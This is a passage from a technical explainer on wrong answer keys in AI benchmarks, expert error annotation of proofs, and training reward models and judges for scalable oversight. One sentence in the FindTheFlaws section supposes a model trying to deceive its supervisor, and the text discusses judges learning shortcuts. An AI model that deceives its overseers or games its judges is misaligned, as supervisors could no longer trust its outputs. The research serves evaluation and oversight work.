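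Most people now use only the Diamond subset, 198 of the 448 questions in the main set. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. The whole project cost about $600 per Diamond question. According to the post, between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, with a best guess near the top of that range. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 5–10% of the questions are invalid.

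GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models because scores have levelled off. Gemini missed only nine of the 198 questions. If Epoch AI is right that 10 to 20 questions are invalid, Gemini must have matched the answer key on at least one of those. The GPQA author expected this. Once a model's score exceeds the share of valid questions, the model can improve further only by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

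High scores also make GPQA less useful for testing oversight, its original purpose. A model that makes only nine mistakes gives researchers too few to measure how often a supervisor catches its errors. They can get more mistakes by using a weaker model or by telling a strong one to argue for a wrong answer.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 10% of the keys are wrong, and a model gives the true answer 95% of the time whether the key is right or wrong. Assume also that its wrong answers never match a wrong key.

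| | Key is right | Key is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Model's answer is wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Only the 855 answers in the top left corner are marked correct, so the model scores 85.5%. It appears to make 145 mistakes but really makes 50. A perfect model would score 90%.

Errors in the key distort the results more when the same key is used to test a judge. A perfect judge would reject the 50 answers that are actually wrong and accept the rest. But the key marks 145 answers as wrong, so the judge's measured true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) would be 50/145, or about 34%. As the model being judged improves, errors in the key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

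If wrong keys are scattered at random, they lower every model's score and shrink the gaps between models, but mostly preserve their ranking. The ranking can change when a model shares the question writers' misconceptions. For example, a second model might be right on 92% of the questions with sound keys and give the key's wrong answer on half of the others. It would score 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 50%, or 87.8%, and overtake the first model, although its true accuracy is at most 87.8% and the first model's is 95%.

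### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describe how they made it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They offered $500,000 in prizes and asked nearly 1,000 contributors for questions with short, definite answers. They first tried each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees.

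This filter makes the test hard, but it also tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to find those questions.

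Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam probably didn't have time to check the answers properly. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. Scale AI then ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

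Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam using outside experts, model-generated solutions and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the other 73% had wrong keys, because some revisions only corrected the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The change in scores allows a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 points overall and by 38 points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, which suggests that those questions make up about a quarter of the exam. The ratios are similar for the other six models in the results table.

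Some of the corrections are debatable. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the fraction of the draft that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because the two runs use slightly different arithmetic on real hardware. The revised key is exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

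Zhai's team used models to help find errors, but the new keys don't seem to copy models' usual answers on a large scale, since the models still got only 43–52% of the corrected questions right. The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the seven models in the same order. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but rankings there also stayed broadly the same.

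### Physicists re-grade six benchmarks

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists why strong models seemed to do badly on six physics benchmarks. For four of these, reviewers looked at the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 143 failures to a flawed question or key, 95 to a grading program that rejected a correct answer, and only 12 to the model.

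Some of the flaws were obvious. One question asked for the ratio of two quantities, each equal to 1 minus a cosine. The ratio can't be negative, but the key gave −√2. The question's author had found the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last step, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or a speed.

Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about what to blame in 56 of them (29%), which a third review then settled. In these disagreements, one person blamed the question or key while the other blamed the grading program (34 cases) or the model (19 cases). The reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have swayed them.

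The effect on GPT-5.6-Sol's scores was large. Here are the three benchmarks with original questions by experts.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Flawed questions or keys | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in HLE | 98 of 202 | 86 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 30 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The corrected HLE score is probably somewhat too high. Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 questions flagged as flawed instead of repairing them, so the score rose because the test got shorter. The model was marked correct on an average of about 96 of 202 questions before the audit and about 91 of 116 afterwards. Dropping the 86 questions is fair if they really were flawed, but nobody reviewed the questions on which the model had matched the key, and some of those keys may be wrong too.

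CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, gives cleaner evidence. Reviewers examined every question regardless of what the model had answered, and were told to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They fixed 29 questions and dropped one, and the grading method stayed the same before and after. The main weakness is that each question had only one reviewer.

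CritPt shows the drawback of a secret answer key. Its official solutions aren't public, so reviewers at Yale worked out their own. Before anyone corrected any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83% against these answers on the 56 reviewed challenges, compared with the 32% reported for all 70 under the official system. Either the official key or its grading program could be at fault, and outsiders can't tell which. Anthropic separately obtained corrections to 31 of the problem statements and measured 88.4% for its model Fable 5.1, which makes it unlikely that the Yale reviewers were simply too generous.

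### Finding suspect keys without experts

Models' answers can help auditors decide which questions to re-read first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from exam design that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. It gives the probability that a model matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

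Here θ is the model's ability, with 0 as the average, and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a sets how sharply it rises. The probability approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones.

If the key is right, stronger models should match it more often. Take a four-option question with discrimination a = 2, difficulty b = 0, guessing rate c = 0.25 and upper limit d = 1. A weak model (θ = −1) matches the key 34% of the time, an average one (θ = 0) 62.5% and a strong one (θ = 2) 99%. If the key is wrong, strong models choose the true answer instead, so d should be near 0. The same three models would then match the key 22%, 12.5% and less than 1% of the time.

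Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of 114 models, using questions on which better models generally did better. They then fitted each question's curve with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d = 0 fitted better. This flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks, most of which test reward models and other judges. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong labels.

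However, these percentages rely on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each label. If strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may make it too, and a correct label would then count as a detected error.

The method also can't distinguish a question with a wrong key from one with a plausible wrong option that attracts stronger models. It flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's keys were right, and suggest that weaker models were guessing while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. They may be right, but six wrong keys would produce the same pattern, and only an expert could tell which explanation is correct.

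Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found that the most common cause of errors was a mechanical rule for assigning labels. In one benchmark, the answer labeled as better on Japanese business etiquette claimed that women are expected to lead meetings, while the other answer gave ordinary advice about titles and punctuality. Other errors came from labels that developers had copied from older benchmarks without checking.

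### Training on wrong keys

A wrong key in a test gives a misleading score, but in training it also changes the model. If the key is wrongly set to −√2, a model that correctly derives 2 − √2 gets no reward. Few attempts will repeat the question writer's mistake and be rewarded for it, so the question mostly wastes computing time. A four-option question is riskier because a random guess will match the wrong key a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces that answer. Ansari and colleagues advise developers to expect some errors in their data and to choose training methods that tolerate them.

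As with raters' mistakes, scattered errors do less harm than errors with a common cause, which a model can learn. Land and Bikel found a possible case in one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with 78% of the preference benchmark labels they had flagged as wrong. Similar reward models agreed with about 38%. Skywork may have trained the model on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or tuned it towards them. Outsiders can't check because Skywork hasn't released the training data.

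Developers can also concentrate the errors by accident if they train only on the questions that the model appears to fail. In the 1,000-question example, 100 of the 145 such questions have wrong keys, so this selection would raise the share of wrong keys from 10% to 69%. The keys to those 145 questions are therefore the ones to recheck first.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee than an expert's answer. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to grade proofs of 200 advanced problems and rejected any submission that introduced its own axiom, since a model could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

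The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which is easy to get wrong. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 5 comes out as 0. A translator could write "a − b is never negative" about natural numbers, and Lean would accept a proof, although the claim is false for ordinary subtraction. A translator can also leave out a condition or include two that contradict each other, and contradictory conditions make anything provable.

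People therefore still have to read the statement. For Ravi and colleagues, experienced Lean users wrote each statement, and at least one other person compared it with the original problem. Checking a statement usually takes far less time than refereeing a proof, because a statement may be a few lines long when its proof runs to hundreds of pages. But the reader also has to check any new definitions it uses.

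Lean is a better source of gold labels for correct results than for flawed ones. An accepted proof shows that the theorem is true, but a proof may be rejected only because of a typing error, and showing that the theorem is false requires a proof of its negation. A Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying prose proof is sound, because the prose may skip a step that the code fills in.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For these roughly 325 manuscripts, readers can concentrate on whether the formal statements match the papers' claims.

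The other 400 or so need referees, which would take around 600 expert-days at First Proof's rate of about a day and a half of specialist time per solution. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error. Lean would reject a proof in which a wrong sign broke a step. But if the wrong sign were in the formal statement and the altered statement were still provable, Lean would accept the proof, and a person would have to notice the error.

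## Marking where a solution goes wrong

An answer key can show that a solution is wrong without showing where. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as its guess and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. One judge rejects the program for this reason, while another rejects it for skipping the last number, which it doesn't do. If the gold label is simply "flawed", both judges get full marks.

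The second judge may have been lucky, or it may have a habit that works on these programs but will fail on harder ones. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 maths solutions written by models, in which experts marked the errors. In the hardest of its four groups of problems, flawed solutions average 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4. A judge could beat chance on that group by rejecting long solutions without checking any mathematics. It would then reject correct solutions to harder problems, which often need more steps.

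A judge may reject a flawed solution without finding its decisive error. Researchers can catch this with error annotation, an expert's record of where a solution goes wrong and why. In meta-verification, they compare the judge's stated reasons with the expert's. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, ran this check on eleven models that judged advanced proofs. The models' average true negative rate was 12 points lower than when only the verdict was scored, even though a rejection that missed the decisive error still earned half credit.

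### One proof, several sets of marks

Researchers have recorded errors in quite different ways. Here is a made-up proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd whole number n.

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers.
2. For example, n = 5 gives 4 × 5 × 6 = 240.
3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is divisible by 4.
4. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 3, and the product is even, so it is divisible by 6.
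5. A number divisible by 4 and by 6 is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.
6. So n³ − n is divisible by 24.

The theorem is true, but the proof has two errors. The product in step 2 should be 120, though the rest of the proof doesn't depend on it. Step 5 uses a false rule, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24.

| What the expert records | Marks for this proof |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Flawed |
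| A label for every step | 1, 3 and 4 correct; 2 and 5 wrong; 6 debatable |
| The first error only | Step 2 |
| A grade from 0 to 7 | 4 |
| The whole chain | Fatal error in step 5; recoverable error in step 2; a comment explaining both |

Step 6 is debatable because it is true and follows from step 5, but the proof hasn't established it. Under the assumed marking scheme, a proof gets one point for the factorisation, two for showing divisibility by 3, three for showing divisibility by 8 (one of them for showing divisibility by 4) and one for combining the results. This proof earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4 of the 7 points.

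A judge that spots the arithmetic slip but misses the false rule would match the first-error label, while one that ignores the slip and explains why step 5 fails would not.

### Labelling steps

PRM800K is an early and influential set of step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected it at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), to train a judge that scores each step of a solution. People labelled the steps of a model's solutions to competition maths problems as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also makes progress, and any other step is negative. A correct step could therefore be labelled negative if its calculation was hard to verify.

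At first, the labellers also rated several alternatives for each step and spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. For about 95% of the final labels, they stopped at the first negative step instead. In the proof above, they would have marked step 1 positive and step 2 negative, and never reached step 5. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify for the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items. The team kept including test items during that phase and removed people whose work got too much worse.

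Zheng and colleagues recorded only the first error in each ProcessBench solution, partly because experts can reasonably disagree about whether later steps are correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be valid while every value in it is wrong. Stopping at the first error also saves money.

First-error labels work poorly for models that correct their own mistakes. If a reasoning model writes a wrong value, withdraws it and then solves the problem properly, the label marks a mistake that no longer matters. Under the definitions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step can count as good because it corrects an earlier one.

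Researchers also have to decide what a step is. Some solutions in ProcessBench had many tiny paragraphs, and others had a few very long ones. Zheng and colleagues had a model re-divide each solution into logically complete steps and discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

The wording of the question also matters. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that search for documents before they answer. One model labelled the steps, and a frontier model audited the labels. Their agreement was high for answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to chance for intermediate reasoning (0.12), where the question was whether a step provided "new useful information". The last figure is rough because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit, but whether a step is useful seems a much vaguer question than whether it is true.

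### Getting experts to agree on the first error

ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam. They still found it hard to mark errors when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three agreed, and discarded the solution if three never did.

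ProcessBench discarded about 30% of solutions this way. Among the solutions kept from the hardest group, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of the correct ones but only 48% of the flawed ones. The discarded solutions probably include many subtle or ambiguous errors, so a judge may score higher on ProcessBench than it would on unfiltered work. However, three experts are less likely to agree by chance when each independently picks one step out of eight or nine than when each chooses between "correct" and "flawed".

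The experts' labels also mark errors in solutions that reached the correct final answer: 3.5% of those to primary-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level problems. These solutions came from models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be quite different. But a developer who rewards only final answers on hard problems may be rewarding a lot of invalid reasoning.

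Invalid reasoning that reaches a correct answer also undermines a popular substitute for expert labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes how developers have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the final answer is correct. This requires no expert, but the labels are noisy and take a lot of computing. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but would get a perfect score, because every continuation should reach 1/4.

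Human labels are still somewhat useful. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a judge trained on pseudo-labels did very badly at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The best result came from a model with additional large-scale supervision of individual steps.

### Grades and whole-proof annotation

Grading a proof on a scale helps a developer choose the best of several failed attempts, because a verdict of correct or incorrect doesn't distinguish a nearly finished proof from nonsense. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, built from 145 competition problems. Three models each attempted every problem, and experts graded the 435 solutions from 0 to 7, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

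Each problem has its own marking scheme. For a problem about the roots of polynomials, a solution earns one point for the set-up and two for each of three further stages. There are also caps, so a proof with a flawed central lemma cannot get more than five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The graders could depart from a scheme and had to give credit to valid proofs that took another route.

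At least two experts graded 41% of the solutions, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than the figure suggests, because average grades in the six competitions ranged only from 1.3 to 3.1. If many solutions deserve 0 or 1, two graders will often give grades within a point of each other by chance. A grade also doesn't identify the error. The made-up proof about 24 got a 4, but a proof that reached divisibility by 8 and never mentioned 3 might get the same grade.

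VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests judges, has the most informative labels of these datasets. It contains 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts read each proof as a whole and fill in these fields:

- the first fatal error, a flaw that stops the argument from establishing its conclusion
- any recoverable errors before it, such as slips in notation or small omitted details
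- a comment on which parts work, which fail and why
- a flag for cases that nobody can judge, such as a corrupted proof or a faulty problem statement.

One of the proofs tries to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to repair. The fatal error is in step 9, which assumes that a shortest curve exists, when the earlier steps show at most that such a curve would have to be a circle. A first-error label would mark step 5, so a judge could match it without understanding why the proof fails. Kong and colleagues chose their protocol for this reason.

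The line between fatal and recoverable errors isn't sharp. The error in step 5 of the proof about 24 looks fatal, because the conclusion rests on a false rule. But one sentence would fix it by noting that one of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8. First Proof's rule would count this as a minor error. In VerifierBench, experts flag such cases for discussion.

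Under this protocol, experts see models' assessments of each proof while they work, which may sway them even though Kong and colleagues tell them not to trust the assessments. The scoring rules count a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a proof whose only fault is a typo counts as incorrect. A developer who would accept that proof can use the fatal-error field alone.

### Where the flawed solutions come from

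The most natural source of flawed solutions is ordinary model output. ProcessBench uses solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models that weren't told to make mistakes. But natural errors go out of date as models improve, and a strong model may produce few of them. Zheng and colleagues also chose equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, so the dataset doesn't show how often these models fail.

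Researchers can get more out of each hour of expert time by picking solutions that are likely to contain subtle errors. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues chose solutions that had the wrong final answer but that their current judge rated highly. In a simulation where a large model replaced the labellers, this method needed about 2.6 times less data than choosing solutions uniformly. In PRM800K, it also lowered the share of solutions with correct final answers, from 85% in the small first phase to 13% in the main phase. If the automatic answer check marks a right answer as wrong, the method can also select correct solutions, much as the difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam collected questions with wrong answer keys.

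Kong and colleagues had no final answers to compare, so they looked for proofs on which repeated runs of a judge disagreed, and dropped the ones that were trivial to judge. This finds borderline cases well, but it probably misses some of the most dangerous ones, because a flawed proof that the judge accepts every time produces no disagreement. The selected proofs were also mostly flawed, and when Kong's team used similar data to train a judge, they had to add about 1,200 repaired proofs to stop it from rejecting too many proofs.

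Experts can write the errors themselves, so they know exactly where each one is and can make it subtle. But this is slow, and they may produce mistakes that a careful person would imagine rather than ones a model would make.

Having a model plant the errors is much cheaper. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) gave a model correct solutions and told it to introduce specific types of error. This makes rare types easy to cover, but the proportion of each type then reflects the researchers' choices. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. If a model changes "x = 3" to "x = 2" and the next line still uses 3, a judge can find the error by looking for a contradiction. People therefore need to review the results.

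### FindTheFlaws

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used several of these sources in *FindTheFlaws*. They tested judges on both verdicts and reasons to learn whether oversight methods help a judge find the real error or only reach the right verdict. The collection has five groups, and these counts include only items that experts marked as reliable.

- Adversarial MedQA has 222 model-written solutions to medical exam questions, selected to be difficult for models. The errors are the models' own.
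- GPQA Diamond Plus has 382 solutions to GPQA Diamond questions, with flaws written by experts.
- Modified TheoremQA has 190 model-written solutions, half of them flawed, to questions that involve applying a theorem.
- Python650 has 1,266 items built around programs, with model-written arguments for and against each program and experts' notes on the arguments.
- CELS has 372 model-written solutions about US law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Experts labelled each of the roughly 4,000 sentences.

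In the match task, a model decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, it explains what is wrong with a flawed solution, and a Claude Sonnet model decides whether the explanation is equivalent to the expert's. Python650 has three versions of the test. In the standard version, the model decides whether a program works. "Meta" adds an argument about the program, and the model decides whether the argument describes the program's correctness accurately. "Alt. Meta" uses only arguments that reach the right verdict by faulty reasoning, such as the judge's rejection of the largest-number program for skipping the last number.

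The match score is F1, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The error-grading score is the share of flawed solutions for which the explanation matched. The table shows the best of eight models on each test. The column for accepting everything is calculated from the numbers of correct and flawed items in each set.

| Set | Match: best model | Match: experts | Match: accept everything | Error-grading: best model | Error-grading: baseline |
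|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | – | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79* |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | – | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.91* |
| Standard Python650 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Meta Python650 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Alt. Meta Python650 | – | – | – | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| CELS Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| CELS Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
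| CELS Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

*For these two sets, the baseline is OpenAI's o3, which was given the correct and flawed solutions side by side. The other baselines are human experts.

On Adversarial MedQA, the clinician scored 0.55, not far above the 0.44 that accepting all 222 solutions would score, and described the same error as the gold annotation only 34% of the time. But this was one person, while the gold labels came from several clinicians, and Recchia and colleagues note that a panel might have done better. In CELS Surgery, where the baseline was the majority vote of three clinicians, the best model and the experts scored about the same. A score of 0.94 there is less impressive than the same score in Adversarial MedQA, because more than two-thirds of the surgery sentences are correct.

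Models that judged solutions equally well weren't always equally good at finding the errors. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o matched the verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the errors. Even the best model correctly explained only 69% of the flaws in this set, while o3 reached 79% when it had the correct solution for comparison. So models were missing errors that they could find with the correct solution. o3 still failed on the other 21%, which suggests that it's sometimes unclear where the first error is, even with both solutions available.

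Arguments with right verdicts and faulty reasoning were the hardest test. The best model's explanations matched the gold annotation in 40% of cases, and the experts' explanations matched it in 26%. Recchia and colleagues examined the failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments whose conclusions were right. This is a problem for any oversight method in which a model presents arguments for its answer to a judge, since a correct conclusion seems to make the reasoning harder to check.

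However, the 26% also casts doubt on the measurement. An argument can contain several errors, but the test used only one expert's description as the gold annotation, even where others were available. A second programmer who found a different but real error would score zero. People and models could therefore be finding real flaws much more often than either figure suggests. A fairer test would collect several experts' descriptions and ask an expert to check any new error that a model reports.

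Grading by a model adds uncertainty. Claude Sonnet models were among those tested, and the grader may give higher scores to explanations written in a style like its own. Kong and colleagues also used a model to grade in VerifierBench, and it agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but their experts had recorded the step numbers of the errors, which makes comparison easier. Each FindTheFlaws result also comes from a single run, and a different prompt might have changed the scores.

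The flaws may differ from those in the output of a model trying to deceive its supervisor. Recchia and colleagues also tested no model newer than spring 2025, and the best ones they tested already matched or beat the expert baseline on most of the sets. That leaves little room to measure today's strongest judges, but researchers can still use the collection to test whether an oversight method helps a weaker judge.

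## Training a judge on annotated data

Experts like First Proof's referees are too slow to score every output in a training run. A judge can score them all once developers have trained it on a few thousand outputs that people have compared, marked or graded. The kind of annotation affects what the judge learns to check.

### Learning from comparisons

A reward model needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer the rater preferred. Developers usually take a language model and add a small component that turns its reading of an answer into a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer B to answer A:

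P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

Suppose a reward model scores the two answers about password storage. It gives 1.5 to the correct answer B and 0.5 to the reassuring answer A, so it predicts that a rater will prefer B with probability σ(1), or 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater preferred B, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater was misled into preferring A. Training changes the scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, so the mistaken label moves them almost three times as much (0.73 against 0.27) as the correct label would.

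Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer is right.

Reward models also need a minimum amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons helped, and larger models generally improved faster. These were GPT-3 models trained on a larger reward model's preferences, so the threshold may differ for current models and human raters.

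### Scoring each step

Training a process reward model requires labels for individual steps, such as those in PRM800K. The trained model gives each step a probability of being correct, and developers combine these probabilities into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. *VersaPRM* lists three other options: the lowest score, the last score and the average.

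The choice can change which solution ranks higher. Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps that each score 0.97, while a flawed one has five steps that score 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99.

| | Product | Minimum | Last step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 20 steps | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Flawed, 5 steps | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Multiplying the step scores favours the flawed solution because each extra step lowers the product. Using only the last step's score also favours it, because the doubtful step in the middle doesn't count. The average ranks this pair correctly, but it can hide a fatal error in a long solution. For example, 19 steps at 0.97 and one at 0.05 average 0.92. The minimum avoids these problems but depends on the judge's score for a single step. *PRISM* (2026) scores steps by the share that are correct, counting neutral steps as half, and adds a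 separate check of the final answer. A higher step score can raise a solution's rank only among solutions with the same verdict on that check.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tested their judge by having it choose among many solutions to each of 500 competition problems. It chose a solution with the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On more than 200 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained only on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The comparison between the two judges is unfair because they learned from different solutions, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where the solutions were the same. In that experiment, the large judge supplied the labels instead of people.

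According to *PRO-Step*, later developers generated step labels automatically, and then had judges write a reason before each step's verdict.

### Writing an analysis before the verdict

A generative verifier writes an analysis of a solution and then gives a verdict. To train one, developers need solutions with gold verdicts, but they don't need experts to write the analyses. In supervised fine-tuning, another model writes several analyses of each solution, and the judge learns to imitate those that reach the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the analyses that reach the wrong verdict, as examples to avoid. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own analyses and receives a reward when its verdict matches the gold label.

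A judge trained this way can give better verdicts without getting better at mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a judge on about 3,000 labelled proofs. When they tested it on a separate set of competition proofs, 54% of the proofs it accepted were valid, up from 23% before training. On hard problems with known final answers, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer barely changed (60% to 63%), but the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers suspect that it had mostly learned to spot missing justifications and similar faults of style.

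A judge could also learn shortcuts from the training data. Mahdavi's team wrote a simple rule that rejects any proof whose problem mentions a triangle and accepts any other proof only if it contains a line of three dashes. The rule judged 65% of the dataset's test proofs correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with dashes. Developers can remove such clues by including equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions from each model and for each problem.

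### Scoring an expert's criteria one by one

A rubric-based judge needs a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, with points for each. It decides whether an answer meets each criterion and adds up the points. For the password question, an expert might give 5 points for explaining that SHA-256 is too fast, 3 for recommending a slow function such as Argon2, and −6 for saying that the current set-up is secure. Answer B scores 8 and answer A scores −6. However, an answer that makes both good points and then tells the user to email everyone their password also scores 8, because no criterion covers that advice.

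Many models can apply a rubric without being trained to, but training on labelled examples can help. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate version of a small model for each of six criteria, such as whether an answer contains made-up information. For each labelled answer, another model wrote a version meant to have the opposite label but be otherwise the same. A different model checked each pair in both orders before it was added to the training data. The judge can learn from these pairs which difference decides the label.

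The untrained model averaged 74.5 over the six criteria, on a measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts. Training on the labelled answers alone raised the average to 87.9, and adding the pairs raised it to 90.4. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 78.6 without any training on these criteria. The small judges were trained on examples labelled by the same conventions as the test, so their higher scores are not evidence that they apply the criteria better than Gemini in general.

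Rubrics helped less with proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that adding a marking scheme or a reference proof to the judge's instructions made no consistent difference to its verdicts. This may be because a valid proof can use an approach the marking scheme doesn't mention.

### From expert annotations to a working judge

Kong and colleagues used both experts' verdicts and their reasons to train AdvancedMathBench's automatic verifier, a judge that grades models' proofs. They built it in five stages:

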